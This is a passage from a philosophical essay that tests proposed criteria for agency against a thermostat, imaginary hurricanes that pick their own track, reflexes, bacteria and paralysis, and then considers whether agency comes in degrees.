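We can test which features a criterion depends on by changing a single feature of a system and checking whether its classification changes. If we add sensors for humidity, sunlight and open windows to a thermostat with no dead band, the heater still depends only on the present readings. We can then add a store of the past day's readings, so that the heater comes on earlier after a cold night.

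A hypothetical hurricane has an eyewall that can be tall or short. When the eyewall is tall, upper winds push the storm north, and when it is short, lower winds push the storm west. The eyewall grows tall when the sea is warmer to the north and stays short when the sea is warmer to the west. Unlike a real hurricane, this storm has an internal variable that determines its track, and it tends to move towards warm water.

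Finally, suppose the storm also keeps a trace of how its winds changed after it moved with each setting. If weakening has followed the usual setting more often than the other, the link between the sea and the eyewall reverses, so the storm adjusts its selection after failure.

The table gives the step at which each kind of criterion changes its verdict.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Storm |
|---|---|---|
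| Strict feedback | Passes from the start | Passes once it selects its track |
| Goals as the best prediction | Moves from a tie towards "agent" as sensors are added | Becomes a close call once it selects its track, and more agent-like once it retunes |
| Self-prediction, given the present surroundings | Scores zero until it has the store | Scores high from the start over short intervals |
| Strange particle | May pass with the store | No change, since its winds still push on its own core |
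| Information needed to persist | Never passes | Passes once it selects its track |
| Adapting to changed effects | Never passes | Passes once it retunes |
| Rules that change with use | Moves from Class I to Class II with the store, but never reaches Class III | Clearly reaches Class III once it retunes |
| Self-maintenance with regulation | Never passes | Arguably passes once it selects its track |

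Kagan and colleagues state that a thermostat with several thresholds, or several types of information, stays in Class I. The store of readings changes the self-prediction score because most of the readings in it at one step are still there at the next. An observer who knew the full history of the surroundings would again get a score of zero, as with the switch's memory.

The storm that selects its track needs information to persist, because scrambling the link between the sea and its eyewall would make it move over cold water more often. This test avoids the earlier difficulty with moving storms between seas, since it would change only which way the storm turned and leave the heat available at each place the same.

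That storm still fails the test of adapting to changed effects. If the upper and lower winds swapped directions, it would keep setting its eyewall to the wrong height until it died, whereas the retuning storm would reverse its link. If the eyewall's height stopped affecting the track, neither setting would work better than the other, so the retuning storm would have no steady tendency toward either. Like the learning thermostat, the retuning storm responds to what its own settings achieve.

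The criterion "must not be weather" gives the same verdict at every step. A meteorologist who discovered the retuning storm would want to know whether it was an agent, and saying that it was made of air would not answer the question.

Some criteria are stricter, and none of these variants meets them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires a system to appraise how much its situation matters, and excludes the thermostat because a thermostat only compares the temperature with a set point. Adding sensors wouldn't make it an agent if they fed a fixed formula, but it is hard to say when weighing several inputs becomes appraising them. Until we can say, we may only be able to check this condition by asking whether the system already seems like an agent.

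### Excluding too much

A clause can also remove cases that we want to keep, and some processes in living things resemble the thermostat. One is the knee-jerk reflex, in which a tap below the kneecap activates a circuit in the spinal cord that makes the leg kick. Kagan and colleagues put simple reflexes in Class I with the thermostat. This seems right, because the reflex alone isn't an agent, even though the person is, and we don't usually think of the kick as something the person does.

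They also suggest that some blindsight may belong in Class II. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, respond to things they aren't aware of seeing and report no sense of agency over their responses. This exclusion is harder to accept, because someone who points correctly at a light after being asked to guess where it is has arguably acted, even if it doesn't feel that way to them.

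Human body temperature stays near 37 degrees Celsius because we shiver when cold and sweat when hot, mostly without deciding to. This is negative feedback, like a thermostat's. A clause saying that fixed feedback loops can't have goals would therefore imply that shivering has no purpose. It is better to say that the loop serves a goal without being an agent, and that the agent is the mammal it belongs to. The body also sets its own target temperature, which it raises during a fever, and the loop helps keep alive the tissues it is made of. A thermostat that needs a warm room to avoid breaking is only partly similar, because it protects itself but doesn't rebuild any of its parts.

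The bacterium is a harder case because it is a whole organism. If we altered a bacterium's motor so that the usual signal for "keep swimming" made it turn, it might be unable to detect the change and correct its behaviour. It would then fail Kenton and colleagues' test for the same reason as the thermostat. They could count the evolution of bacteria as part of the system, as they count the thermostat's designer. But the bacterium would owe its agency to its ancestors, and many biologists would want to say that the cell itself is looking for food.

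Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set a much higher standard. Their agent builds a model of the world, uses it to compare possible actions, and can reliably carry out the best one. In their example, someone deciding whether to walk to campus values the exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10, and thinks there is a 0.8 chance of rain. Walking is then worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she should take the bus if that is worth more. This requirement excludes the thermostat and both imaginary storms, and presumably the bacterium too. Adlam and colleagues don't regard that as an error, because they want to study human deliberation, and they allow that other fields may need other concepts. But a biologist who used their requirement to exclude thermostats would presumably have to exclude bacteria as well.

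Paralysis is a problem for nearly every criterion based on behaviour. Someone who is fully conscious but can't move at all produces no outputs, so the hypothesis that she does nothing predicts her behaviour better than any goal could. If nurses feed her regardless of what she knows, scrambling her knowledge of the room might not shorten her life, in which case that information has no survival value. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to be able to change how it interacts with its surroundings, and she can't. Yet she can still plan, hope and decide. Kagan and colleagues say that a brain's capacity for agency is not diminished when the body can't carry out intended actions.

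We can repair most of these criteria by asking what the system would do if we restored its connection to the world and left the rest as it was. If a device translated the woman's brain activity into speech, she would start making requests, and would make different ones if the nurses began to misunderstand her. The repaired criteria still exclude the thermostat, because it would follow the same rule as before if we reconnected it to its heater. But we have to restrict the repair to connections, because a heap of metal could do almost anything if we rebuilt it.

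### Agency by degrees

We may not need to exclude the thermostat. If agency comes in degrees, a thermostat could have so little that calling it an agent would be misleading. Abel and colleagues note that an account of this kind is possible, although Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions are all-or-nothing. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (2017), which concerns artificial limbs that learn from their users, also finds that it is not easy to identify agency as present or absent in a non-human system, and proposes degrees of agency instead.

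Adlam and colleagues describe a well-known hierarchy of agents from Russell and Norvig's work on artificial intelligence. The lowest level is the simple reflex agent, which applies fixed rules to what it senses now, and the thermostat is a standard example. A robot vacuum cleaner that remembers where it has been is one level up. A robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that arrives on time is higher still, followed by a taxi that also weighs cost and comfort. The thermostat counts as an agent in this hierarchy, but its place at the bottom explains why people hesitate to call it one.

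This approach is attractive because it doesn't require adding and defending a clause to exclude the thermostat. But it works only if the unwanted cases score near zero, and clocks and hurricanes can score highly on the self-prediction measures.

Whether a score is near zero can also depend on how we add it up. Suppose a thermostat's heater is on half the time, and its goal lets us predict every reading perfectly. We then gain one bit per reading over guessing by coin toss, or 525,600 bits in a year with one reading a minute. A person's choice between two careers gives us at most one bit. Dividing by the number of readings would remove the thermostat's lead, but the thermostat and the person would then score the same.

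There may be no single scale of agency, as López-Díaz and Gershenson's partial order suggests. Ohmura and colleagues instead sort agency into levels, and observe that philosophical discussions of morality and free will typically assume the fourth level.

We would still need a cut-off for some purposes, such as deciding which machines to test for dangerous goals. We could set it at the level of goal-directedness a machine needs to cause the kind of harm we are worried about, and then see where the thermostat falls. If we instead set it just above the thermostat in order to exclude it, the exclusion would again be ad hoc.
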